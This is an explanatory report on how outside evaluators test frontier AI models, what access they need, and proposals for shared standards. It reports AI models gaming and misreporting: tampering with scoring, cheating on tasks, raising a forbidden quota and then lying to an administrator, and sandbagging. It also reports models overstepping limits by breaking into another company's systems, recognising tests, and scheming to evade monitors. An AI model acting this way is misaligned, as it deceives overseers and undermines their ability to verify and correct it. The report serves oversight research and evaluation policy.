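# Independent evaluators' access to frontier AI models, and common safety standards for their developers

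## Who evaluates frontier models from outside, and why access matters

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest of Anthropic's Claude models or OpenAI's GPT models. The companies that train them, which also include Google and Meta, are called developers. Independent evaluators are organisations that no developer owns or governs. They test the models or review developers' safety practices to establish how dangerous the models are and how carefully developers handle the danger.

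The public uses a frontier model as a finished product, with its safeguards on and often with its reasoning hidden. An evaluator may need much more, such as a pre-release version, a version without safeguards, internal test results, or a conversation with the engineer who ran the training. An evaluator's access is whatever it gets to see of the model or the company. Nearly all of this access comes from the developer, so the company being evaluated largely decides what the evaluator can see.

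### Testing a model and reviewing a company

A safety evaluation is a structured attempt to find out whether a model can do, or tends to do, something seriously harmful. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the basic question is "How safe is a given AI model?" but concedes that there is no perfect answer, so evaluators ask narrower questions.

The outside tests of o3 and o4-mini, two models that OpenAI released in April 2025, illustrate the range of such evaluations. OpenAI (2025) summarised them in its system card, the safety document that a developer publishes alongside a model. The nonprofit METR gave the models software tasks and estimated the length of task that each could complete half the time, which was about an hour and a half for o3. METR also found that o3 cheated in 5 of 24 runs of a task to make a computation faster, tampering with the scoring function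 instead, for example by patching the timer. Pattern Labs, a security organisation, set hacking challenges, and o3 solved 16 of the 19 easy challenges, 7 of the 13 medium and none of the 4 hard. Apollo Research tested for deception. In one scenario, an agent had 100 computing credits and was told not to change the quota. It raised the quota to 500, and when an administrator asked about this later, it said it had stayed within the limit.

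A capability score of this kind is a lower bound on what a model can do. The same model may do better with better prompts, better tools or further training. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the work of drawing out a model's full ability. In METR's tests, o1-preview, an earlier OpenAI model, did no better than the best public model METR had already evaluated, but METR could not confidently put an upper bound on what o1-preview could do. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes an independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities, and considers the science too young to certify that any system is safe.

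An evaluator can also review a company's practices, examining how the developer reached its conclusions or how it runs its models day to day. The evaluator may not run any tests of its own. In May 2026, for example, METR (2026) published a review of one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which presents the company's evidence and arguments about how dangerous its current models are. METR used some material that Anthropic had not made public to assess the company's argument that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low.

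Sometimes outside evaluators' only practical option is to review a developer's tests. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI trained a copy to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what harm a malicious user could do with a modified version. Few organisations outside the big developers have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company asked outside assessors to criticise its methods and results over several weeks, changed the procedure in response, and gave reasons for the recommendations it turned down.

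A model's test results also don't show whether the monitors at the company that runs it cover every place where staff use the model, or what happens when a monitor raises an alarm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend on such procedures and controls as much as on the model. METR has tested some of these controls directly. It reports that one of its staff members spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities by March 2026.

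### Why the developer's own account may fall short

Developers run extensive safety tests on their own models and know them far better than any outside evaluator does. The most familiar reason for wanting outside evaluation as well is commercial pressure. A company racing its rivals to market loses time with every extra week of testing, and loses more if the tests turn up a reason to delay.

An honest developer can also be wrong about its own model. Its staff choose the tests, build them and interpret the scores, so a mistaken assumption can go unquestioned at every stage. OpenAI cites protection against blind spots and "self-confirmation" as reasons for bringing in outsiders.

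Developers will not publish some of the best evidence about a model's safety, because it could help criminals or competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples, and proposes that evaluators see the material and tell the public what they conclude from it. Apollo Research, itself an evaluator, also argues that an outsider who has read the sensitive material can make a developer's claim more credible while disclosing only the conclusion.

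*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published in November 2026, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers therefore have to take METR's word instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement only to the extent that METR is competent, independent and free to disagree.

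### Why evaluators depend on developers

Before release, a frontier model runs only on machines that its developer controls. Outsiders cannot buy or borrow a copy of the model, its training records or the company's internal messages. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan said that companies give access voluntarily, and "you have to stay on their good side." He attributed short testing windows and limited access to this voluntary arrangement. Other testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model, with a cap on how fast they can use it that they reach before they can finish a thorough evaluation.

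METR had fairly generous access for the time when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the final version of the model and a "railfree" version, let it read the raw chain of thought (the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer), and updated its answers to a METR questionnaire. But METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the published account.

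Critics argue that outside evaluators depend on the developers they evaluate, and that goodwill does not remove this dependence. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, partly because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges is right about authority, at least for voluntary arrangements. But an evaluator without authority may still be useful, because a developer that expels its evaluator has to do so publicly.

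### Who the evaluators are

The best-known evaluators are research organisations, mostly nonprofits. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests how much models can do on their own and whether they could escape human control. Its founder, Beth Barnes, left OpenAI in the summer of 2022, partly because she believed a neutral third party should be developing such tests, according to TIME. METR has since worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon.

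Apollo Research focuses on scheming, which its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines as an AI covertly and strategically pursuing goals its developers did not intend. SecureBio works on biological risk, and its Virology Capabilities Test is one of the outside benchmarks OpenAI has used. Transluce builds tools for examining how AI systems behave.

Companies have also entered the field. The consulting firm Accenture evaluates Anthropic's models through its specialist AI business, Faculty. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it computes an answer.

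Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government institutes that test frontier models. The US center began as the US AI Safety Institute, and a former member told Lawfare that its mandate then included testing models before deployment. Both had early access to o3 under agreements with its developer.

### From tests before release to staff inside the company

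OpenAI has supported outside testing of early model versions since GPT-4, which it released in March 2023. METR was then a project called ARC Evals within another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation that December. Over the next two years, pre-release testing became the usual pattern. A developer finishes a model, gives a few outsiders brief access to it, and publishes a summary of their findings at launch.

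Testing time fell from six months for GPT-4 to under a week for o3, according to unnamed testers cited by TechBriefly (2025). They said they had found some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months. One person testing o3 called the shorter timeline "reckless." Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, responded that the company had "a good balance of how fast we move and how thorough we are."

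Anonymous, second-hand complaints are weak evidence, but METR made a similar complaint under its own name when o3 came out on April 16, 2025. In remarks that the technology news site TechCrunch quoted, METR said it did its evaluation "in a relatively short time" and with only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. It expected that more elicitation would produce higher scores. OpenAI said METR worked for 15 days on earlier versions of the models, with a subset of the company's internal results to help with interpretation. That was longer than the testers who reported having under a week, but far less than the six months that testers reported for GPT-4. Short tests mostly err by missing abilities that a model has, which makes it look safer than it is.

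More time would not have met METR's deeper objection, made in January 2025, that models can be dangerous before release because a developer's own staff use them first. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* took up this problem by assessing the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It was based on a month-long pilot in which each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models. Outside the pilot, some testers were telling Axios by July 2026 that they now had days where they had once had weeks.

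That same month, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. It was one of several such incidents that summer, and it changed the argument because the harm occurred during development, before the finished model was tested. Apollo Research concluded that testing the final version could not have caught it, and that outsiders need to be present much earlier, with the same access as employees. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to offer that service, but the order of events supports it.

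In September 2026 the heads of the leading developers came to support embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside a developer with continuing access to its systems, documents and people. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedding evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge on September 12. On September 18, Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture, and more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking every frontier developer to embed evaluators on terms that would protect their independence.

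Developers began granting access within weeks, but unevenly. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team what it calls employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team had six people, with desks and company equipment. On November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but thought the arrangement fell short of what Altman had promised.

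### Why access and standards need each other

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed embedding as "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments", meaning promises by competing developers to slow down or take more care. Each company has reason to fear that the others will cheat, and the signs of cheating would mostly be in training runs and internal decisions that rivals never see. A common safety standard, a set of requirements or tests that several competitors apply in the same way, would have the same problem. If nobody outside can check whether developers comply, a careless company can claim to meet the standard without doing the work that a careful one does.

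Outside evaluation also depends on common standards. Developers have so far written their own safety policies; METR's list of February 2025 covered eight companies, including Amazon and xAI. An evaluator who confirms that a company has followed its own policy has shown that it met a standard it set itself, and a company with a weaker standard can earn the same verdict. Shared tests would help only if they still distinguished between models. Amin Karbasi, chief AI scientist at Cisco, told Axios of "a crisis in benchmarking", saying that when every model scores 95%, the companies may simply be training on the test.

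In September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The AI Evaluator Forum letter cites one early attempt, a set of terms called AEF-1, and asks for such terms to become standard and enforceable.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted a US-led body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokerage firms. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour by themselves. Besides measurement standards, Bogen wanted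 a way to tell outside parties when a model fails a check and a requirement that developers fix the problems evaluators find.

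## Matching the access to the safety question

An evaluator who asks only for "full access" gives a developer little reason to agree. By default, OpenAI gives outside assessors models that it intends to release, and it gives more access only when an evaluation requires it. So the evaluator has to show why the access is needed, working backwards from the safety question. The evaluator can start by stating the claim under test in a form that could turn out to be false, then list what could make a test of that claim misleading, and request the access that removes each problem.

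An evaluator might test the claim that a model cannot give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. The public version may refuse to answer, and a refusal is scored the same as not knowing the answer, so the evaluator asks for a version without refusal training. Poor elicitation may also lower the score, so the evaluator asks for time, tools and the prompts that worked best for the developer. The test may also ask the wrong questions. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, gives the example of a bioweapons test that measures only general knowledge of microbiology. To check for this problem, the evaluator needs the developer's test designs and a biologist to read them.

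One convincing demonstration through ordinary access is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. Showing that it cannot is harder, because the evaluator has to rule out every explanation for the model's failure other than inability. Most requests for deeper access are for this purpose.

If the developer refuses part of the request, the evaluator can still publish a narrower claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives a sample conclusion that states the three weeks of testing and the access used, and reports only "no evidence" of reliable help with novel cyberattacks. An evaluator can also decline to draw any conclusion. Apollo Research's list of assessments, *A Science of Scheming*, records that Apollo declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but gives no reason.

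### What each kind of access makes possible

Black-box access lets an evaluator send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the minimum for an informative audit. It works with any model design, evaluators can easily repeat their queries, and it carries less risk than deeper access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sets out its limits. Evaluators cannot try every possible input, so they try the ones they think of and often miss jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only after a hidden trigger. A developer that knows the test can also correct the model's answers to its questions without fixing the underlying flaw.

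The next step is access to a version of the model without its safeguards. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many also run classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous inputs and outputs. A "helpful-only" model answers any request. When OpenAI assessed ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it had a panel of experts try their own biological scenarios on such a model. The experts scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

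To test the safeguards, by contrast, evaluators need them all switched on, as they will be for the public. Being able to switch off one layer at a time also helps evaluators see which layer stopped an attack. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American government institutes several versions of their classifiers, along with the classifiers' scores and lists of known weaknesses.

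Raw chain of thought helps an evaluator understand why a model failed a task. The model may have been unable to do it, or it may have refused, misread the question or deliberately underperformed. OpenAI accepts that some deliberate underperformance might be visible only in the reasoning.

Fine-tuning means training the model further on examples that the evaluator chooses. Some of the best evidence for its value comes from a contest that Taylor, Black and colleagues ran with staff from UK AISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic (*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, 2025). A model sandbags when it conceals what it can do. A red team prepared five models and trained two of them to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. It also gave models odd but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, to cause false alarms. A blue team then had to find the sandbagging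 models.

The blue team first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internals. It classified one of five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and flagging all three harmless models. After another 80 hours, with permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, which is still worse than chance. But training on a single correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of every sandbagger, while training on other tasks did not. The harmless models sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

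Fine-tuning therefore seems better for finding out what a model can do than whether it was hiding anything. This conclusion rests on only one blue team and a handful of models. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than a model that underperforms in pursuit of its own goals.

White-box access lets evaluators work with the model's internals, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), the activations it computes from them as it answers, and gradients, which show how small changes would alter the output. Evaluators can use gradients to search for successful attacks automatically. They can also train probes, simple detectors that check the activations for signs of something like deception. In the sandbagging contest, probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but also raised false alarms, partly because of the red team's decoy habits.

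Evaluators increasingly want to see internals, partly because models have become better at recognising tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) put the rate of this "evaluation awareness" at 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in later experimental models. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py" during a test. When Apollo assessed Meta's Muse Spark in May 2026, it found the highest rate it had observed so far. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out that asking a model whether it is being tested is not much help, because the question itself suggests a test.

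An evaluator who reads only a model's chain of thought will miss any signs of test recognition that the model doesn't write down. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Mythos Preview, which found written signs of test recognition at a rate of 0.8% and unwritten signs, detected in the model's activations, at a rate of 6.5%.

Apollo also worked with OpenAI to test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, by editing o3's reasoning partway through tests. Removing the model's thoughts about being evaluated raised its rate of covert rule-breaking from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such thoughts lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Ordinary black-box access does not allow this kind of editing. It also does not allow steering, which means altering a model's activations. Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview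 to treat tests as real and saw some kinds of misbehaviour increase.

Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" access for access to information about how a developer built, tested and deployed a model. Training data can show whether the model has already seen the test questions, or which dangerous subjects the developer filtered out. The developer's own test results can help when an outside test goes wrong, as METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol did. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

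METR's usual estimate of task length was about 11 hours if it counted runs with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. METR instead relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

To answer questions about a company's practices, evaluators need internal documents and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors read release checklists, records of decisions and logs of problems that staff raised with their managers. They would then interview people in safety, security, policy and product teams to find out whether the company works the way its policies describe. Evaluators can also test some practices directly, as METR did when it attacked Anthropic's monitoring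 system. In October 2026, METR's *Updates* reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks on a similar attack at OpenAI and found several new vulnerabilities.

The minimum access for the main kinds of claim is roughly as follows.

| Claim | What could make a test misleading | Minimum access |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do a dangerous task | Cheating; a task too easy to matter | Black-box queries with full transcripts |
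| The model cannot do a dangerous task | Refusals, weak prompts, too little time, sandbagging | A version without refusal training or classifiers; raw chain of thought; fine-tuning; good tools; several weeks |
| The safeguards withstand attack | Too few attacks; a test setup that differs from the public one | The production system with safeguards on; controls for each layer; details of the design and known weaknesses |
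| The model does not misbehave covertly | Rare behaviour, test recognition, motives missing from the written reasoning | Raw chain of thought; a large query allowance; activations and steering; records of incidents in real use |
| The company follows its own safety procedures | Policies that differ from practice; documents the company selected | Decision records and incident logs that the evaluator samples; interviews across several teams |

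The row on covert misbehaviour is the least certain. An evaluator could have all the access it lists and still be unsure whether a model is hiding something, because nobody has shown that probes or steering reliably reveal this.

### Proposals for graded access

Researchers were asking for most of these things by 2023. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) listed fine-tuning, model internals, older versions of the model and information about training. The same year, a report by Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager for the Oxford Martin School investigated what access outside researchers needed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) cites their report among its evidence that developers' interfaces were too shallow and inflexible for much of this work. Bucknall and Trager were among the researchers who proposed "structured access", in which outsiders study a model through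 an interface the developer controls, without receiving a copy.

Casper and colleagues generalized the complaint in January 2024, when publicly known outside audits were almost entirely black-box. They concluded that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny, and that readers cannot interpret an audit unless it discloses the access its auditors had. Their point about disclosure still holds, though their description of current practice is dated because developers now often share reasoning and helpful-only versions.

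By 2026 the discussion had moved on to how much access is enough. Charnock and colleagues separate three things that a developer can give or withhold, namely access to the model, information about it, and time. They then define three levels:

- **Access Level 1** gives black-box access that includes helpful-only versions, raw chain of thought and control over the classifiers. It comes with basic information and at least 20 business days.
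- **Access Level 2** adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, and log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each word. The developer also describes its own test methods in detail.
- **Access Level 3** adds activations, gradients, a detailed breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports, with more than 20 business days to use them.

The levels are meant to clarify the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining it precisely. Charnock and colleagues suggest the first level for minor updates, the second for significant jumps in capability, and the third only for cases such as a release decision that depends on the results. They think the second is "clearly within reach" today, but developers have not always provided even the first in recent evaluations.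 Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of confidence that an audit can support, which depend partly on the auditors' access. At the lowest level, auditors test one system for a few weeks to a few months and take most of the company's statements on trust. They can find obvious dangers and glaring gaps in the paperwork, but not deliberate concealment. At the second level, auditors spend months, also use interviews and internal records, and can catch sloppiness or selective reporting of test results. At the third, they oversee the company continuously for years and should catch most concealment. An audit at the fourth level would remain reliable even if the company were determined to deceive its auditors, but this is not yet feasible.

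The paper recommends the lowest level for all frontier developers and the next one for the most advanced. Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce co-wrote it, and these organisations would be natural candidates to carry out the audits. That doesn't make the scheme wrong, but developers had less input into it.

The labels in these schemes do not match. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues class its basic form as grey-box, a middle category for partial access to internals. Charnock and colleagues also class a model's raw scores for each possible next word as grey-box, but Brundage and colleagues include them at their lowest level, alongside black-box access. The two sides of an agreement could therefore understand "grey-box access" quite differently, so it is safer for the agreement to list each form of access it covers.

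### Developers' objections

Developers worry first about protecting their secrets. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that evaluators could use log-probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture. Someone with access to gradients and activations might recover some of its weights. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. A helpful-only model is also dangerous if someone who would misuse it gets access. Attackers target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys, which worked only for public models, and had later probed its public systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

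The usual reply is that evaluators can run white-box tests through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers, and that contracts and secure workspaces reduce the remaining risk. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) gives a more careful answer by distinguishing two kinds of secret. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a developer can keep it on its own machines and limit how much leaves. An algorithmic trick may fit in a sentence, and network controls can't stop an evaluator from remembering it. For such secrets the developer has to rely mostly on confidentiality agreements, which makes its reluctance to grant deep access easier to understand.

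Some developers have also argued that deep access is unnecessary. Casper and colleagues quote Google telling the European Union in 2021 that there would "always be better methods" of checking an AI system's performance than reading its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. That was a reasonable point about source code, which reveals little about what a trained model will do, but it is a much weaker argument against access to activations, which developers now use in their own safety tests. Apollo proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own evaluators used, unless the developer can show that the outside evaluators don't need it.

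The other main objection is the time and computing power required. Providing secure access takes up the time of staff who are already busy, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that repeating a developer's tests in full takes a lot of both. It would prefer outside evaluators to focus on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person to save time.

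Brundage and colleagues estimate, with "very high uncertainty", that an audit at their lowest level would cost about $300,000 to $600,000, and one at the next level $1 million or more. These are small sums for a frontier developer. Few of its engineers can answer an evaluator's questions, and their time is probably scarcer than money, especially in the weeks before a release.

A developer may still refuse access. Brundage and colleagues propose that if a developer refuses without adequate justification, auditors should be able to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can.

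### When to test

Testing before release suits claims about what the public will be able to do with a model. The European code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests or rerun those that failed. But a long window can delay release, and the developer may keep changing the model during it, so the version that evaluators tested may differ from the one the public gets. At their second level, Brundage and colleagues would have auditors check that the two versions match.

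Claims about a developer's own use of a model need to be tested earlier, since that use begins before release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company unknowingly uses a scheming model for its AI research, and the model gains access and resources undetected. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, from the policy research institute IAPS, proposes that a developer write a risk report whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

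The safety questions also change. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes examining whether a developer's internal incidents point to worse misalignment, whether its AI agents could get away with causing serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up its research. To answer these questions, the evaluator needs incident records, a view of the monitoring system and evidence of how staff use the model.

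Apollo argues for going earlier still, into training. A scheming model could pass every test of its final version if it misbehaved only when it was safe to do so and if nobody could follow its reasoning. Partway through training, the same model might be clumsier or more open about its aims. Apollo is "very uncertain" that this would happen but considers it likely enough to start preparing. It proposes three kinds of training-run assessment:

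- **Checkpoint evaluations** test saved versions of the model from different points in training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests for the evaluator, or let the evaluator explore the checkpoints directly.
- **Data inspections** examine what the model learned from, including the tasks it practised and the rewards it received. To limit exposure, a developer could choose two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently and share only the data used between them, or begin with an old training run.
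- **Process reviews** go through a log of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded.

Process reviews address a problem that would not show up in the training data alone. If a developer adds training examples with more pleasant reasoning each time it sees alarming reasoning, every fix may be sensible, but together they could teach the model to produce reasoning that merely looks acceptable. METR raised a similar concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. It found the model's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because a developer that catches and reports such behaviour would probably catch worse. But if a later model misbehaved much less, METR believes traditional testing before release could not establish whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection.

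Training-run assessments would not delay a launch, because evaluators can work while training continues. But Apollo intends to offer these assessments, and admits that nobody yet knows how to test properly for scheming, even with perfect access. Checkpoint evaluations that the developer runs itself are the easiest place to start, because the evaluator never needs to see the training data. Data inspections require much more trust, and the method for them does not exist yet.

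### How many runs a rare behaviour requires

Even with the right kind of access, an evaluator may not have enough of it. Suppose the claim is that an AI agent deletes evidence of its mistakes in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. The evaluator performs *n* independent runs and never sees it happen. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing nothing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

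(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With a bound of 3/*n*, 300 clean runs rule out a rate of 1 in 100, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. If the behaviour appears once, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and ruling out 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 runs.

If each run lasts half an hour and uses 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), the test needs 15,000 hours of running time and 3 billion tokens. To finish in two weeks, the evaluator would have to keep about 45 runs going at once, day and night. If setting up and fixing the test takes the first week, that rises to about 90. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the tokens would cost $30,000, which is affordable in an audit costing several hundred thousand dollars.

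The query limit is more likely to cause trouble. This test needs about 150,000 tokens a minute for the whole two weeks. With a cap of 50,000, the evaluator could finish only about 10,000 runs, and could claim at most that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. An evaluator who does this calculation before signing the agreement still has a chance to negotiate the cap.

Somebody also has to find the behaviour in 30,000 transcripts. An automated monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them leaves 300 for people to read. If it also misses half the real cases, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The result applies only to the mix of situations in the test. If the 30,000 runs are spread over 100 scenarios, each scenario gets 300, which is only enough to rule out a rate of 1 in 100 or higher in that scenario.

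Deeper access can make some of these runs unnecessary. With log-probabilities, an evaluator can calculate how likely a model is to give a particular short answer, without sampling until it appears. This is less useful for a long task that can go wrong in many ways.

Test recognition is a harder problem. Suppose the model recognises a fraction *q* of the tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other runs provide evidence, so the bound becomes 3/((1 − *q*)*n*). At Hobbhahn's figure of 20.6%, the evaluator needs a manageable increase from 30,000 runs to about 38,000. But this correction assumes that the unrecognised tests are typical of real use. A model may be most likely to recognise a test when the scenario offers a tempting chance to misbehave, in which case the unrecognised runs are mostly ones where it would have behaved well anyway.

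If the model recognises every test, *q* is 1 and no number of runs is enough. The evaluator doesn't know *q*, and the Mythos Preview figures suggest that estimates based on reading the chain of thought can be far too low. A larger query allowance is then the wrong thing to ask for. Steering or editing the model's reasoning might help, as might records of its real work inside the company, where there is no test to recognise.

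## What outside teams may see compared with employees

Developers have so far offered outside teams four main kinds of arrangement: a short test before release, a review of documents, METR's assessment of four companies at once, and a place inside the company. By 2026 even a short test could include a model's raw chain of thought. The larger difference between the arrangements is how much of the company the outside team can see.

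### Tests before release

The terms of pre-release testing improved in about a year, as METR's tests of o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol illustrate. METR tested earlier versions of o3, but it had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and could read the model's raw chain of thought. Each test still covered only one model that OpenAI was about to release, and OpenAI decided what METR learned about the company.

EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, had warned about harnesses (also called scaffolds), the software around a model. A better harness could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one, so even a thorough test of the model alone may miss part of what the agent can do. Evaluators who use their own harness may be testing a weaker agent than the one the developer's engineers already use.

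### Document reviews

Some safety claims rest on evidence that nobody can check by querying a model. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that the model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR could not have judged the quality of that survey by testing Opus 4.6, however long it had access to the model.

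In 2025, METR had similarly reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report. METR reported that Anthropic gave it three kinds of private evidence: existing internal documents, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. For its review of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6, METR (2026) again received the unredacted text, along with other materials.

The Japanese editor 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reported that Anthropic gave SecureBio the unredacted February risk report and 110 pages of additional material for a trial review of its chemical and biological section, then answered more than 70 questions over two months. SecureBio published its review in July. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6's help with known weapons was very small but not negligible, and that the risk from novel weapons was low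 but quite uncertain. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review.

Private material can also change a reviewer's mind. On October 20, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. The public version omitted examples of worrying past behaviour and of how the company's monitors had responded. After reading them in the private version, METR rated two of the risks higher than it would have from the public information alone, according to 春夏冬.

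A document reviewer still depends on what the developer has written down and on knowing what to ask for. Even SecureBio's seventy questions covered only what SecureBio thought to ask. An employee also learns things nobody thought to ask about, by reading a colleague's message or noticing that people have stopped mentioning a project.

Some reviews draw on much more than the document under review. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, used a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. METR had obtained both for its wider study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold by then.

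### How METR made the Frontier Risk Report

Each of these reviews covered one company, and often one model. In November 2025, METR (2025) announced that it planned to assess companies periodically, with their cooperation, to establish whether the frontier AI industry as a whole posed a significant near-term risk of losing control of its systems.

The Frontier Risk Report was the pilot for this plan. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, and the assessment window ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including the raw chain of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about those models' capabilities, its internal use and monitoring of AI, and the pace of progress.

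METR assessed each company's situation instead of certifying a particular model. It designed the assessment to be repeated on a schedule, whether or not a release was imminent.

METR combined the companies' information with its own tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists six benchmarks, four of them METR's, and eight open-ended challenges, including working out how to mimic sunlight. To judge whether AI agents might attempt something harmful, METR looked at public reports, incidents companies had reported to it privately, and cases where models cheated on its own tasks. It also considered what behaviour the companies' training encouraged.

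METR gave little weight to benchmarks that measure a model's tendency to misbehave, or to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. That seems right, given how often models recognise tests. But an evaluator can reasonably set such tests aside only if it has better evidence, and METR's evidence included records that companies do not normally share with outsiders.

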